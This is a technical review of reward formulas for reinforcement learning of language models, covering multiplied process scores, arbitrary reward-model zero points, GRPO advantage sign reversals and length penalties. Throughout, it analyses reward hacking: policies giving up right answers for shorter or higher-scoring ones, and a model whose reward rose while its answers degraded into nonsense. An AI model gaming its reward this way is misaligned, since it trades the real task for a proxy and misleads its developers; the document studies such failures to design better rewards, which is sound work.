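On one training set, outcome-only training averaged 55.8 per cent accuracy over four tests, and the first stage alone averaged 65.9. The gated stage then raised accuracy only to 66.4 but cut the average response from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens. Using both rewards from the start gave 61.0 per cent, which supports the idea that a gate works better once the policy succeeds fairly often. Partial credit does not explain all of the first stage's gain, because the subquestions also show the policy how to approach the problem.

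When all the attempts in a group fail, EnGRICH instead tries to produce a success by having the model revise one of them. The model sees a list of missing and wrong points but isn't told which response is better. If the revision picks the right response, it replaces the original, though with only two responses to choose from, a revision can succeed just by switching its choice. In a group of four, a successful revision with a reward of 1.5 gets an advantage of +1.125 and each of the others gets −0.375, because EnGRICH subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Removing the revisions lowered the benchmark average from 70.3 to 69.3, and more than half of that drop came from one benchmark.

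Rewarding a solution only when its answer and every step are correct makes rewards even rarer. Zhang and colleagues tested this strict rule on a very small model, using artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. They trained the model on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested it on problems with 15 to 20. Rewards that included the steps raised first-attempt success by 4 to 5 per cent, and the strict rule also improved results. The strict rule probably worked because the training problems were only slightly too hard for the model, so fully correct solutions were not too rare. The test also counted a solution as correct only if its steps were correct, which is what the strict rule had rewarded.

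### Trading right answers for better work

Like the additive reward, the product can favour a policy that gets fewer answers right but has higher process scores. A policy with a success rate of 0.50 and an average process score of 0.5 earns 0.25, while one with a success rate of 0.30 and an average process score of 0.9 earns 0.27.

Multiplying the outcome reward by the process score still lets a better process score make up for a lower success rate. Training raises the average reward, which is p × s, where p is the success rate and s is the average process score of correct answers. This average increases whenever s rises by a larger factor than p falls. Li, Lou and colleagues claim that multiplication removes the compensation found in additive rewards, but this holds only within a single failed attempt, which earns nothing for its process score because r = 0.

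The product makes trading accuracy for a higher process score much less dangerous on hard questions, where adding the process score to the outcome reward can give a policy an incentive to stop solving them altogether. Suppose a policy solves a question 5 per cent of the time and can raise its process score s from 0.5 to 0.9. Under the product, its success rate could fall only to about 2.8 per cent before its expected reward dropped below the original level.

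Li, Lou and colleagues also say that the product eliminates the coefficient λ, but their length factor has its own coefficient, α, which determines how much accuracy a model can lose for shorter answers and still gain reward. With α = 1, cutting a correct answer from average length to half of that raises the share of the reward it keeps from a half to two thirds. Shorter answers therefore earn more on average unless they are correct at least a quarter less often. With α = 1/3, that threshold is an eighth. The team's results fit this arithmetic, since at α = 1 answers became much shorter but accuracy improved little over the starting model.

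At the milder setting of 0.33, accuracy did not visibly suffer. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, using 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1 per cent and 11,079 tokens for ordinary GRPO. A model that can improve its process score by cutting waste does not have to give up correct answers.

An ablation in *SCOPE-RL* shows more directly that a policy can give up right answers for shorter ones. One version of the gated stage left out the score for useful steps, so a right answer earned most by being short and free of low-value steps. Responses shrank from 6,948 to 4,281 tokens, and average accuracy fell from 65.9 to 58.8 per cent, even though wrong answers still earned nothing.

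A minimum reward for right answers limits how much accuracy a policy can trade for better work and still gain reward. Let the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer be *a* when the work is as bad as possible and *b* when it is perfect. Moving from the worst work to the best can raise the expected reward only if the policy keeps more than *a*/*b* of its successes. The table gives this threshold for four of the formulas, with λ = 1 for the critique score and a valid format for the step-matching reward.

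| Reward for a right answer | Worst work (a) | Perfect work (b) | Successes the policy must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, r × s | 0 | 1 | any above 0% |
| Step matching | 0.25 | 1.11 | 22% |
| Critique score, 1 + q | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Hint progress, 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, h/4) | 0.6 | 1 | 60% |

None of these minimums prevents a policy from trading accuracy for quality. The EnGRICH team acknowledges that its guarantee holds for any two individual choices but does not ensure that the policy with the highest expected reward is the most accurate. Raising the minimum protects accuracy but weakens the incentive to improve quality. With a minimum of 0.6, a policy that solves a question 10 per cent of the time can gain at most 0.04 in expected reward by improving its work, compared with 0.1 under the plain product.

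## Reward models whose zero point is arbitrary

When a program can't judge the result of a task, such as writing a letter of condolence, developers usually learn the outcome reward from people's preferences, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned a language model on example answers. They then trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer, and used its scores as the reward for training the first model with PPO. A reward model's score can be any number, and its sign usually means nothing. But if the score is multiplied by a process score, its sign determines whether a better process raises or lowers the reward.

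### What comparisons leave open

Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

σ(r_A − r_B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Scores of 3 and 1 give A an 88 per cent chance of winning, and so do scores of −1 and −3. The training loss, −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other), also depends only on the difference. Adding a constant to every score therefore changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so the training data cannot determine where zero lies. They do determine the scale, since doubling both scores would raise the prediction from 88 to 98 per cent.

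Statisticians resolve the ambiguity by adding a condition, such as the requirement in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) that the scores of all the items sum to zero. This works for a fixed list, where zero means the list's average, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has written yet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single score is not the probability that an answer is correct, and that converting it to one takes a separate calibration step.

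The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proves that adding any function c(x) of the prompt x leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. One prompt may have only positive scores and another only negative ones. Multiplying these scores by a process score would reward good work on some prompts and penalise it on others.

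Developers can fix the zero point by training the reward model on ratings instead of comparisons. If the model has to predict ratings from 0 to 4, its squared error includes any gap between its average score for a prompt and the average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without that part of the error, using four rated answers to each of 5,239 prompts. Without it, the larger model ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1 against 75.3 per cent of pairs correct), but when it picked the best 30 per cent of answers across all prompts, their average rating was 0.12 points lower. Common benchmarks test only how well a model ranks answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can do well on them even if the same score corresponds to different quality on different prompts.

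The same team measured how much this happens in six open reward models, three of which were trained on ratings. In HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers, differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variation in people's ratings but 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in the models' scores. Those differences in the models' scores do carry some information about helpfulness. On an older set, HelpSteer, subtracting each prompt's typical score made all six models worse at picking helpful answers across prompts, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

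A useful score can still lack a stable zero point. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30 per cent of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. Better answers in HelpSteer2 may explain some of the increase, but if a designer had set zero at that cut-off, a much larger share of answers would score above zero on the new data.

### A length penalty that rewards long answers

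Li, Lou and colleagues' length control, GR3, multiplies the reward by 1/(1 + α × length/average length). They set α = 0.33 for mathematics and code, where a checker supplies the outcome. If a developer applied the same factor to a raw reward-model score of −2, an answer half the average length would get about −1.72 and one twice the average length about −1.20. The longer answer would score about half a point higher for the same quality.

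The table shows how two changes affect this answer. The first adds 5 to every score. The second applies the transformation GR3 uses for chat, with a reference answer that also scores −2.

| Reward before the length factor | Half the average length | Average length | Twice the average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, −2 | −1.72 | −1.50 | −1.20 |
| Raw score plus 5, 3 | 2.58 | 2.26 | 1.81 |
| Sigmoid of the difference from the reference, 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

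The reward models in the first two rows predict the same human preferences, but the factor encourages long answers with one model and discourages them with the other.

This reversal is easier to learn than the one in stock picking, where the policy has to predict which portfolios will lose money. If every answer to a prompt has a negative score, longer answers always get a higher reward.

*Reward centring*, a routine step that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends, can make the problem worse. It subtracts a running mean from the scores, which is harmless under GRPO if the score is the whole reward. But if a developer then multiplies the centred scores by a length factor, roughly half of all answers get a negative reward, and among those answers the factor favours the lengths it was meant to discourage.

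Li, Lou and colleagues write that multiplication extends naturally to arbitrary reward scales. This holds when the scale is stretched but not when its zero is moved. Weng, Bi and colleagues compared GR3 with their own method in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (September 2026), and they state the missing condition that GR3 needs non-negative rewards for its length control to push in the intended direction.

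### Measuring against a reference answer

In chat training, GR3 meets this condition because it scores each answer against a reference answer to the same prompt, using the sigmoid:

R = σ(raw score − reference score)

Li, Lou and colleagues give training stability as their reason for the formula, but it also solves the zero-point problem. Any constant specific to the prompt appears in both scores and cancels. The result, R, always lies between 0 and 1, so a higher length factor always raises the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, R is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference, so zero means an answer that is certain to lose.

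The drawback is that poor answers all get rewards close to zero. An answer 5 points below the reference has R = 0.007. With α = 0.33, cutting its length from twice the average to half the average raises its reward by less than 0.002. For an answer level with the reference, the same cut raises the reward by 0.13. A small effect on poor answers suits length control, but if a designer multiplied R by a score for careful reasoning, careful reasoning would add almost nothing to the reward for a weak answer.

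The reward for improving a poor answer shrinks as well. Moving from 5 points below the reference to 4 adds only 0.011 to R, whereas moving from level with it to 1 point above adds 0.23. GRPO can magnify these small differences when all the answers in a group are about equally poor, but they stay negligible in a group that also contains good answers.

Good answers also score close together, near 1, where the length factor has its full effect. For an answer of average length that is 5 points better than the reference, another point of quality raises the final reward by about 0.003 when α = 0.33. Shortening the answer by 2 per cent raises it by slightly more. At the much smaller α that Li and colleagues used for chat, the extra point of quality would raise the reward by much more than shortening the answer would. But Weng and colleagues ran GR3 on open-ended tasks with values of α from 0.1 to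 0.6, so this trade-off between quality and length can matter in practice.

Weng and colleagues reduced the crowding by halving the difference before applying the sigmoid. An answer 5 points below the reference then gets 0.076 instead of 0.007. The curve is also half as steep in the middle, which makes closely matched answers harder to tell apart. They used the group's median score as the reference, which removes the need for a separate reference answer and keeps the rewards centred on 0.5 as the policy improves. With a fixed reference, nearly all the rewards end up close to 1 once the policy learns to beat it easily.

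### Evidence for bounded rewards

Keeping the reward within fixed limits also has a benefit that doesn't depend on multiplication. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter model on raw reward-model scores and on several transformed versions. With raw scores, the reward kept rising while the answers deteriorated. When a user asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, one trained model replied with mystical nonsense about nebulae and "celestial gardens".

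The table shows each trained model's length-adjusted win rate against the model it started from, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The last column uses the checkpoint that scored best on a separate test during training.

| Reward | Win rate after one pass through the data (%) | Win rate at the best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.0 | 69.9 |
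| Rescaled to 0–1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid of the difference from a reference score | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| Sigmoid of the difference from reference answers | 70.8 | 69.4 |

The rescaled score and the sigmoid, the two rewards with fixed upper and lower limits, avoided the collapse. The sigmoid was more stable over a second pass through the data. But every version reached about the same peak, so the transformation doesn't improve the best model, though it gives developers more time to stop training before the model gets worse.

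Fu and colleagues attribute the sigmoid's benefit mainly to PPO's critic, a model that learns to predict future reward and has trouble when rewards are large. GRPO has no critic. In their GRPO runs, the raw score caused no reward hacking, and the sigmoid was only slightly better late in training. For a developer who uses GRPO and multiplies scores, the strongest reason to apply the sigmoid is therefore that it makes every reward positive.

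A sigmoid of the raw score did clearly worse than a sigmoid of the score minus a reference answer's score, and one reference answer worked about as well as ten. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, and subtracting a reference score puts the untrained policy near that point. An arbitrary zero can therefore cause trouble even when nobody multiplies the reward by a second score, because any curved transformation affects some parts of the scale differently from others.

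### Llama 2's switch between safety and helpfulness

A threshold on a reward-model score raises the same difficulty. For the chat models that *Llama 2* (2023) describes, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, each with scores between 0 and 1. The combined reward followed a switching rule:

- if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score;
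- otherwise, it was the helpfulness score.

A safety score of 0.15 is the sigmoid of a raw score of about −1.73. If the safety model's raw scores had all been 1 point higher, its predictions about pairs of answers would have been the same, but an answer at the threshold would have scored 0.32 and passed. Meta gave the threshold a meaning by testing it on labelled answers. Of the answers that scored below 0.15, 89 per cent were unsafe, but these made up only 55 per cent of the unsafe answers in the test. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer that the threshold missed would receive its helpfulness score as its reward.

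The switch can also penalise an improvement. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.05. If its safety score rises from 0.14 to 0.16, its reward drops from 0.14 to 0.05. This happens because the rule treats scores from two separate models as though they shared a scale.

After the switch, Meta converted the chosen score back to an unbounded number and *whitened* it by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This was safe because the only other term in the reward was a subtracted penalty for drifting from the original model. Multiplying the whitened score by a length factor would have reversed the factor's effect on every answer below the mean.

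Later work replaced the switch with formulas in which both scores always count. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) adds transformed scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and finds that the sum works like a logical "and". Fu and colleagues describe the transformation as the logarithm of the sigmoid of the score minus a reference score. If one answer matches the reference on both counts and another is 3 points better on helpfulness but 3 points worse on harmlessness, the raw differences sum to zero for both. The transformed scores sum to −1.4 for the first answer and −3.1 for the second.

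Adding the logarithms of the two sigmoids gives the logarithm of their product, so an answer must still do well on both counts to score well. But each term is the logarithm of a number below 1, so it is always negative. A negative term works in a sum, but multiplying it by a process score would reward poor work on every answer.

OpenAI's training for GPT-5 also moved away from a sharp boundary. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for helpfulness, including indirect help such as pointing the user to a safe alternative. The resulting models were considerably more helpful than models trained to refuse, and their safety mistakes were less severe.

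## How comparing answers within a group changes the signs

GRPO updates the model according to advantages, not rewards, so an answer with a reward of −0.1 can become more likely if the other answers to the same prompt did worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) assumes that reward hacking often starts when an imperfect reward model gives a bad answer a positive advantage. A process score can also give an advantage the wrong sign, even if the judge that supplies the score makes no mistakes. An *advantage sign reversal* is a change from a positive to a negative advantage, or the reverse, caused by adding such a score to the reward.

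### When every answer in the group fails

Suppose a policy answers a hard question four times and is wrong each time, so r = −1 for every answer. The process scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Process score s | Product r × s | Advantage from r alone | Advantage from r × s | Advantage from r + λs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.37 | +1.37 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.34 | +0.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.34 | −0.34 |
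| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | +1.37 | −1.37 |

The products have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. All four rewards are negative, but two are above the mean, so training makes those answers more likely, and it reinforces the poorest work most. Adding the process scores to the outcome rewards instead of multiplying gives exactly the opposite advantages for any positive weight λ.

*CoRPO* (2025) states the general rule that a failed answer gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is above the group's mean. This happens most often early in training and on hard tasks, where the mean is strongly negative. *CoRPO* treats every positive advantage for a failed answer as a mistake. That is debatable, since reinforcing the most careful of four failures could teach the policy something useful, but this argument doesn't justify reinforcing the most careless one.

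Keeping the process scores close together does not help. If the four scores were 0.99, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.91, the advantages would be exactly the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, work this out for an added score b with weight λ. When all the answers in a group have the same outcome, subtracting the mean removes the outcome and leaves

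A = λ(b − mean of b) / (λ × standard deviation of b + ε)

where ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero. Unless λ is tiny, it cancels. Gwak and Ritter gave their added score at most 0.05 points of influence on outcomes of +1 and −1, so it could never lift an answer with the worse outcome above one with the better outcome. In a unanimous group, it still produced advantages of the usual size. They trained without reference answers and counted agreement with the majority as success, so a group could also be unanimously wrong.

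Groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong are common. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes of 0 and 1. A second score would have supplied the whole training signal for those answers. With outcomes of +1 and −1, multiplying the outcome by that score would favour better work in the all-right groups and worse work in the all-wrong groups.

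The ratio of all-wrong to all-right groups depends heavily on difficulty. If a policy succeeds 40 per cent of the time, failed answers outnumber successful ones by three to two. But with groups of four, all-wrong groups are five times as common as all-right ones, and with groups of eight they are about 26 times as common. In mixed groups, process scores have less influence because differences in outcome account for much of the standard deviation. Group comparison therefore strengthens the incentive for poor work on hard prompts, though the policy must still be able to identify such prompts when they recur.

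A length penalty has a similar effect if it applies to wrong answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) analyses a group of two wrong answers, in which the shorter one gets an advantage of +1 and the longer one gets −1, even if their lengths differ by a single token. If the penalty applies only to right answers, both advantages are zero.

Another option is to stop comparing answers with their group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, even in unanimous groups. It proves that the average update from all-failed groups then raises the chance that at least one answer in a group succeeds. However, using r × s itself as the advantage would still put the failures in the wrong order. The four failures would get −0.9, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.1, so training would discourage all of them, but it would discourage the best work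 nine times as strongly as the worst. Multiplication causes the wrong order, and comparison within the group then turns the smallest penalty into a reward.

### What multiplication adds to the advantage

Li and colleagues, who designed the length control GR3, split the product's advantage into parts. Let R be the outcome reward and S the auxiliary score, with group means μR and μS, and let σRS be their covariance, which is positive when better outcomes tend to come with higher scores. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage is

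RS − E[RS] = R(S − μS) + μS(R − μR) − σRS

where E[RS] is the average product in the group.

The term R(S − μS) is the answer's outcome times the difference between its score and the group's average score. An above-average score raises the advantage if R is positive and lowers it if R is negative. The term μS(R − μR) is the group's average score times the difference between the answer's outcome and the group's average outcome. The covariance is the same for every answer and makes the advantages sum to zero. In the group of four failures, every R equals μR and the covariance is zero, so only −(S − μS) remains.

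The table applies the formula to a group with one right answer (outcome +1) and three wrong ones (outcome −1). One of the wrong answers has S = 0.1, and the other three answers in the group have S = 0.9.

| Answer | R(S − μS) | μS(R − μR) | −σRS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, S = 0.9 | +0.20 | +1.05 | −0.10 | +1.15 |
| Wrong, S = 0.9 (two answers) | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.10 | −0.65 |
| Wrong, S = 0.1 | +0.60 | −0.35 | −0.10 | +0.15 |

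The careless wrong answer has a positive advantage even though the group contains a right answer. Its poor process score contributes +0.60, which outweighs the −0.35 from being wrong. If wrong answers had R = 0, their products would all be zero, and none of them could exceed the group's mean.

Li and colleagues compare this with the additive reward, where the auxiliary score contributes λ(S − μS) to every answer, good or bad. They conclude that multiplication makes length control weak when the task reward is low and stronger as the task reward rises. Their analysis assumes that R and S lie between 0 and 1, but the identity holds for any numbers, so it also describes the failure with negative outcomes. Their conclusion holds only when outcomes vary within the group. If all the answers are equally poor, dividing by the standard deviation restores length control to full strength.

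### Right answers that training discourages

Non-negative rewards prevent penalty evasion, but they allow the opposite fault, in which a right answer gets a negative advantage. Suppose that right answers have r = 1 and wrong ones r = 0. If p is the share of right answers in the group and μ is their average process score, the mean product is p × μ. A right answer therefore gets a negative advantage when

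s < p × μ

If half the answers are right and μ = 0.8, training discourages right answers with scores below 0.4. If all the answers are right, that cutoff rises to 0.8. This may be useful when the score measures sound reasoning, because it discourages lucky guesses. It is harder to defend when the score measures brevity, since some problems need a long solution.

*DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three right and three wrong answers. A length penalty reduces the right answers' rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong answers' rewards stay at 0. The longest right answer's advantage drops from +1 to about −0.2.

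Weakening the penalty cannot rule this out. Li and colleagues prove that when nearly all the answers in a group reach the top reward, at least one of them must get an advantage of zero or less, because the advantages sum to zero. They therefore aim to protect only a right answer of average length, and choose the largest penalty that does so in at least 99.9 per cent of groups. They also discard groups in which every answer reaches the top reward, because even this weaker condition fails there unless all the answers are equally long.

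A negative advantage for a right answer is mathematically valid. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer leaves the average REINFORCE update unchanged, and a reward that is higher for short answers is meant to shift probability away from long ones. But when every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only by length, so the update may encourage short guesses as well as short solutions.

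### The two-thirds threshold in Metis-1.6

In *Think Twice*, a report on the Metis-1.6 language models, Vollmer (2026) works out when one length reward discourages right answers. Under this reward, a right answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median right answer in its group and 0.5 if it was longer. Wrong answers earned 0.

More generally, let p be the share of answers that are right, q the share of right answers that count as short, and 1 − λ the reward for a long right answer. The group's mean reward is then

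p × [q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)] = p × [1 − λ(1 − q)]

Every long right answer has a negative advantage when 1 − λ is below this mean, which happens when

p > (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − q))

With λ = ½ and q = ½, the threshold is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. In a group of 16, ten right answers give a mean of 0.47, so a long right answer, which scores 0.5, is still slightly above average. Twelve right answers give a mean of 0.56, so training discourages all six long right answers. Reducing the penalty to λ = 0.1 raises the threshold to about 95 per cent, but it stays below 100 per cent for any positive λ.

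Vollmer used this reward to train a version of the 10-billion-parameter Logos model on mathematics and science. The table tracks its scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the February 2026 HMMT, a mathematics competition.

| Training step | GPQA Diamond (%) | Median GPQA answer (tokens) | HMMT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.9 | 978 | 12.1 |
| 40 | 43.9 | 1,122 | 36.4 |
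| 50 | 41.4 | 1,002 | 42.4 |
| 78 | 34.3 | 676 | 24.2 |

By step 78, the average share of correct answers in a group had passed 56.7 per cent, so some groups were above two thirds. Vollmer attributes the decline to negative advantages on valid solutions of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. On this account, short reasoning did not cause the decline, because answers at step 40 were already short and still good.

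But excessive shortening could explain the decline even if crossing two thirds made no particular difference. The median answer at step 78 was 40 per cent shorter than at step 40. The reward compares the length of each right answer with the median for right answers, so about half count as long however short they all become, and the reward keeps favouring shorter ones. The evidence is also limited, since the fall on HMMT from step 50 to step 78 corresponds to six problems out of 33.

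Vollmer's remedy is a clamp that replaces any negative advantage of a right answer with zero:

A ← max(0, A) for every right answer

Wrong answers keep their negative advantages and short right answers their positive ones. Vollmer used the clamp in later runs for code, knowledge and tool use. The knowledge run raised the HMMT score from 12.1 to 33.3 per cent. However, these runs lasted only 2, 18 and 20 steps, and the run without the clamp was still doing well at step 40. Vollmer did not repeat the mathematics and science run with the clamp, so no run directly tested whether it would have prevented the decline.

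*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) had already proposed a stricter rule, which raises the advantage of every right answer to at least the smallest positive value in the group and caps the advantage of every wrong answer at zero. The cap is necessary because the paper's reward gives −1 to responses that exceed the maximum length, which can pull the group's mean below the reward for an ordinary wrong answer.

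These rules weaken the pressure on length but do not remove it. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so a long solution with an advantage of zero can still become less likely when training makes shorter ones more likely.

### Letting correctness set the sign

The same fault occurs when designers add scores. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) show this in *GDEPO* for models that write mathematical proofs in Lean. Their reward is a weighted sum of correctness and other scores, such as one for brevity. If the right answers have a lower average total than the whole group, at least one right answer must have a negative advantage. This happens when wrong answers lead on the other scores by more than correctness adds to the total.

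Yan and colleagues present this condition as necessary too, but Vollmer's reward is a counterexample. If half the right answers are short and half are long, their average reward is 0.75. This is above the mean of any group that contains a wrong answer, but the long right answers can still fall below that mean. Reversals can therefore happen in many more groups than the condition covers.

In *GDEPO*, the proof checker's verdict sets the sign of the advantage, and the other scores set only its size. Let Ŝ be an answer's combined score on everything except correctness, rescaled so that the lowest in the group is 0 and the highest is 1. A right answer gets the advantage Ŝ and a wrong one gets −(1 − Ŝ). The four failures with process scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 would get advantages of 0, −0.375, −0.625 and −1, so training would discourage the lowest-scoring failure most and the highest-scoring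 one not at all.

The rule applies only to problems where the share of right answers is at or below a set threshold. Above that threshold, the method returns to ordinary group comparison so that the other scores can refine proofs the model already gets right. But right answers are most likely to get negative advantages in those groups, so the rule doesn't protect them where Vollmer's derivation suggests protection matters most.

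Yan and colleagues compared three ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter model, averaging ten runs of each.

| Training | MiniF2F (% proved) | MathOlympiadBench (solved of 360) | PutnamBench (solved of 644) | Average tokens on MiniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 84.8 | 61 | 27 | 9,641 |
| All scores, ordinary GRPO | 83.2 | 59 | 24 | 7,903 |
| All scores, sign set by correctness | 85.3 | 62 | 31 | 9,008 |

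Under ordinary GRPO, the extra scores made the proofs shorter but reduced the number of correct ones. Using correctness to set the sign reversed that drop and kept part of the reduction in length. The comparison is imperfect because each method was trained on the mix of problems that suited it best. Hard problems made up 30 per cent of the data for the new rule and 20 per cent for the other two methods, which may account for some of the gain on PutnamBench.

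### Reversals when quality comes in degrees

In writing and conversation, there is no proof checker to set the sign, and the answers in a group may differ only slightly in quality. A small adjustment for length can then move an answer from one side of the group's mean to the other. Suppose two answers have quality rewards of 0.62 and 0.58, and the better one is three times as long. GR3's length factor, at a strength of α = 0.3, reduces the rewards to 0.43 and 0.50, which shifts the positive advantage from the better answer to the worse one.

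Weng and colleagues measured how often this happens by computing the advantages for stored groups of answers from training, before and after applying GR3 with α = 0.3. They then replaced the graded quality rewards with 0 or 1 in four ways, for instance by giving 1 to the best quarter of each group, and repeated the calculation on the same answers.

| Source of the quality reward | Signs reversed, graded rewards (%) | Signs reversed, 0 or 1 (%) |
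|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 5.08 | 0.10 |
| Judge with a marking scheme | 18.56 | 0.15 |
| Judge giving an overall score | 11.54 | 0.66 |
| Average | 11.73 | 0.30 |

In most groups, the difference between rewards of 0 and 1 is too large for the length factor to offset. If three quarters of the answers in a group have a reward of 1 and most of those are of average length, an answer with a reward of 1 gets a negative advantage only when it is longer than about 2.4 times the average.

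The figure of 0.30 per cent probably understates the problem in mathematics, because the test has nothing equivalent to groups in which every answer is right. In those groups, the outcome alone gives every answer an advantage of zero, and any length factor gives the longer answers negative advantages. Weng and colleagues note that their test does not reproduce training with right and wrong answers.

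To see whether the reversals do harm, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GR3 and corrected only the advantages whose sign had changed. Their measure is the share of the quality gain that a model keeps, where training on quality alone counts as 100 per cent and the untrained model as 0. Ordinary GR3 kept 75.5 per cent while making answers about a third shorter. With similar shortening, the three corrections did better:

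- setting the reversed advantages to zero kept 86.8 per cent;
- restoring their sign but not their size kept 83.6 per cent;
- restoring both kept 80.0 per cent.

All three results suggest that reversals cause some of the loss. Discarding the affected answers worked best, which is odd because restoring the original advantages should have worked at least as well if wrong signs were the whole problem. The differences among the corrections may be due to chance. Weng and colleagues report repeated training runs only for their main comparison, where GR3's result had a standard deviation of about 4 points across runs.

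Their own method, QGLAS, first computes advantages from quality alone, leaving length out of the reward. It then adds a bonus to answers with a positive advantage that are shorter than the average such answer. All other advantages stay the same, so no sign can change.

The bonus grows with the group's overall spread of quality rewards and shrinks when the answers with positive advantages differ clearly in quality. In a typical group from the reported training, an answer 10 per cent shorter than the reference length gains about 0.04, and the bonus cannot exceed about 0.18. Brevity therefore matters most between answers of nearly equal quality.

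QGLAS shortened answers about as much as GR3 and kept 102.0 per cent of the quality gain, averaged over three training runs. Its average score was higher than GR3's in all three. The 2 points above 100 come entirely from creative writing, as scores for following instructions and for hard prompts fell slightly. The overall difference from quality-only training is smaller than the variation between runs. A larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, kept 98.4 per cent of the gain with QGLAS and 70.2 per cent with GR3.

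Preserving signs accounts for only part of this result. Weng and colleagues also trained a version that used the same bonus strength in every group, fixed at the average from full QGLAS training. It still preserved every sign, but it kept only 82.0 per cent of the quality gain, about as much as the corrected versions of GR3, even though it shortened answers slightly less than full QGLAS. When the rewards in a group are close, a fixed bonus can exceed the quality differences and rank a weaker short answer above a better long one, while both advantages stay positive.

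Another ablation kept the variable bonus but added it to the reward before computing advantages. This version reversed about 1 per cent of signs and kept 87.9 per cent of the gain, more than the fixed-strength version that reversed none. But among the versions with a variable bonus, more reversals went with greater losses. A version that also penalised long answers reversed 2.7 per cent of signs and kept 83.4 per cent of the gain. One that also gave the bonus to low-quality answers reversed 3.8 per cent and kept 74.6 per cent.

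Weng and colleagues justify preserving signs only by assuming that training on quality alone already moves the policy in a useful direction and that length should change that direction as little as possible. This is reasonable for brevity, which few designers value for its own sake. It is less convincing for a score that measures sound reasoning when the main reward depends only on the outcome. If every sign were preserved, a lucky right answer in a mixed group could never get a negative advantage, however bad its reasoning.

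## Formulas that keep quality valuable on both sides of zero

If sound reasoning is worth having even when an attempt fails, the reward should rise with the process score s whatever the outcome reward r. Some other scores should increase the penalty for failure. Liang and colleagues, for example, multiply outcomes of ±1 by 1 + λ × novelty, intending a more novel wrong answer to lose more. With novelty scaled from 0 to 1, this factor never drops below 1, so a wrong answer always loses at least one point. Under r × s, a process score between 0 and 1 can shrink the penalty, and a score of 0 removes it entirely.

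### Six rewards side by side

The table compares six reward formulas for a success (r = +1) and a failure (r = −1), each with careless work (s = 0.2) and careful work (s = 0.9). The slope is the change in reward per unit of s.

| Reward | Success, s = 0.2 | Success, s = 0.9 | Failure, s = 0.2 | Failure, s = 0.9 | Slope, success | Slope, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product: r × s | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.90 | +1 | −1 |
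| Additive: r + 0.5s | 1.10 | 1.45 | −0.90 | −0.55 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Shifted product: (r + 2) × s | 0.60 | 2.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | +3 | +1 |
| Bonus for successes only: r + 0.5s if r > 0, otherwise r | 1.10 | 1.45 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Trade-R1: r × (0.5 + s) for gains, r × (2 − s) for losses | 0.70 | 1.40 | −1.80 | −1.10 | +1 | +1 |
| Variant: r × s for gains, r × (2 − s) for losses | 0.20 | 0.90 | −1.80 | −1.10 | +1 | +1 |

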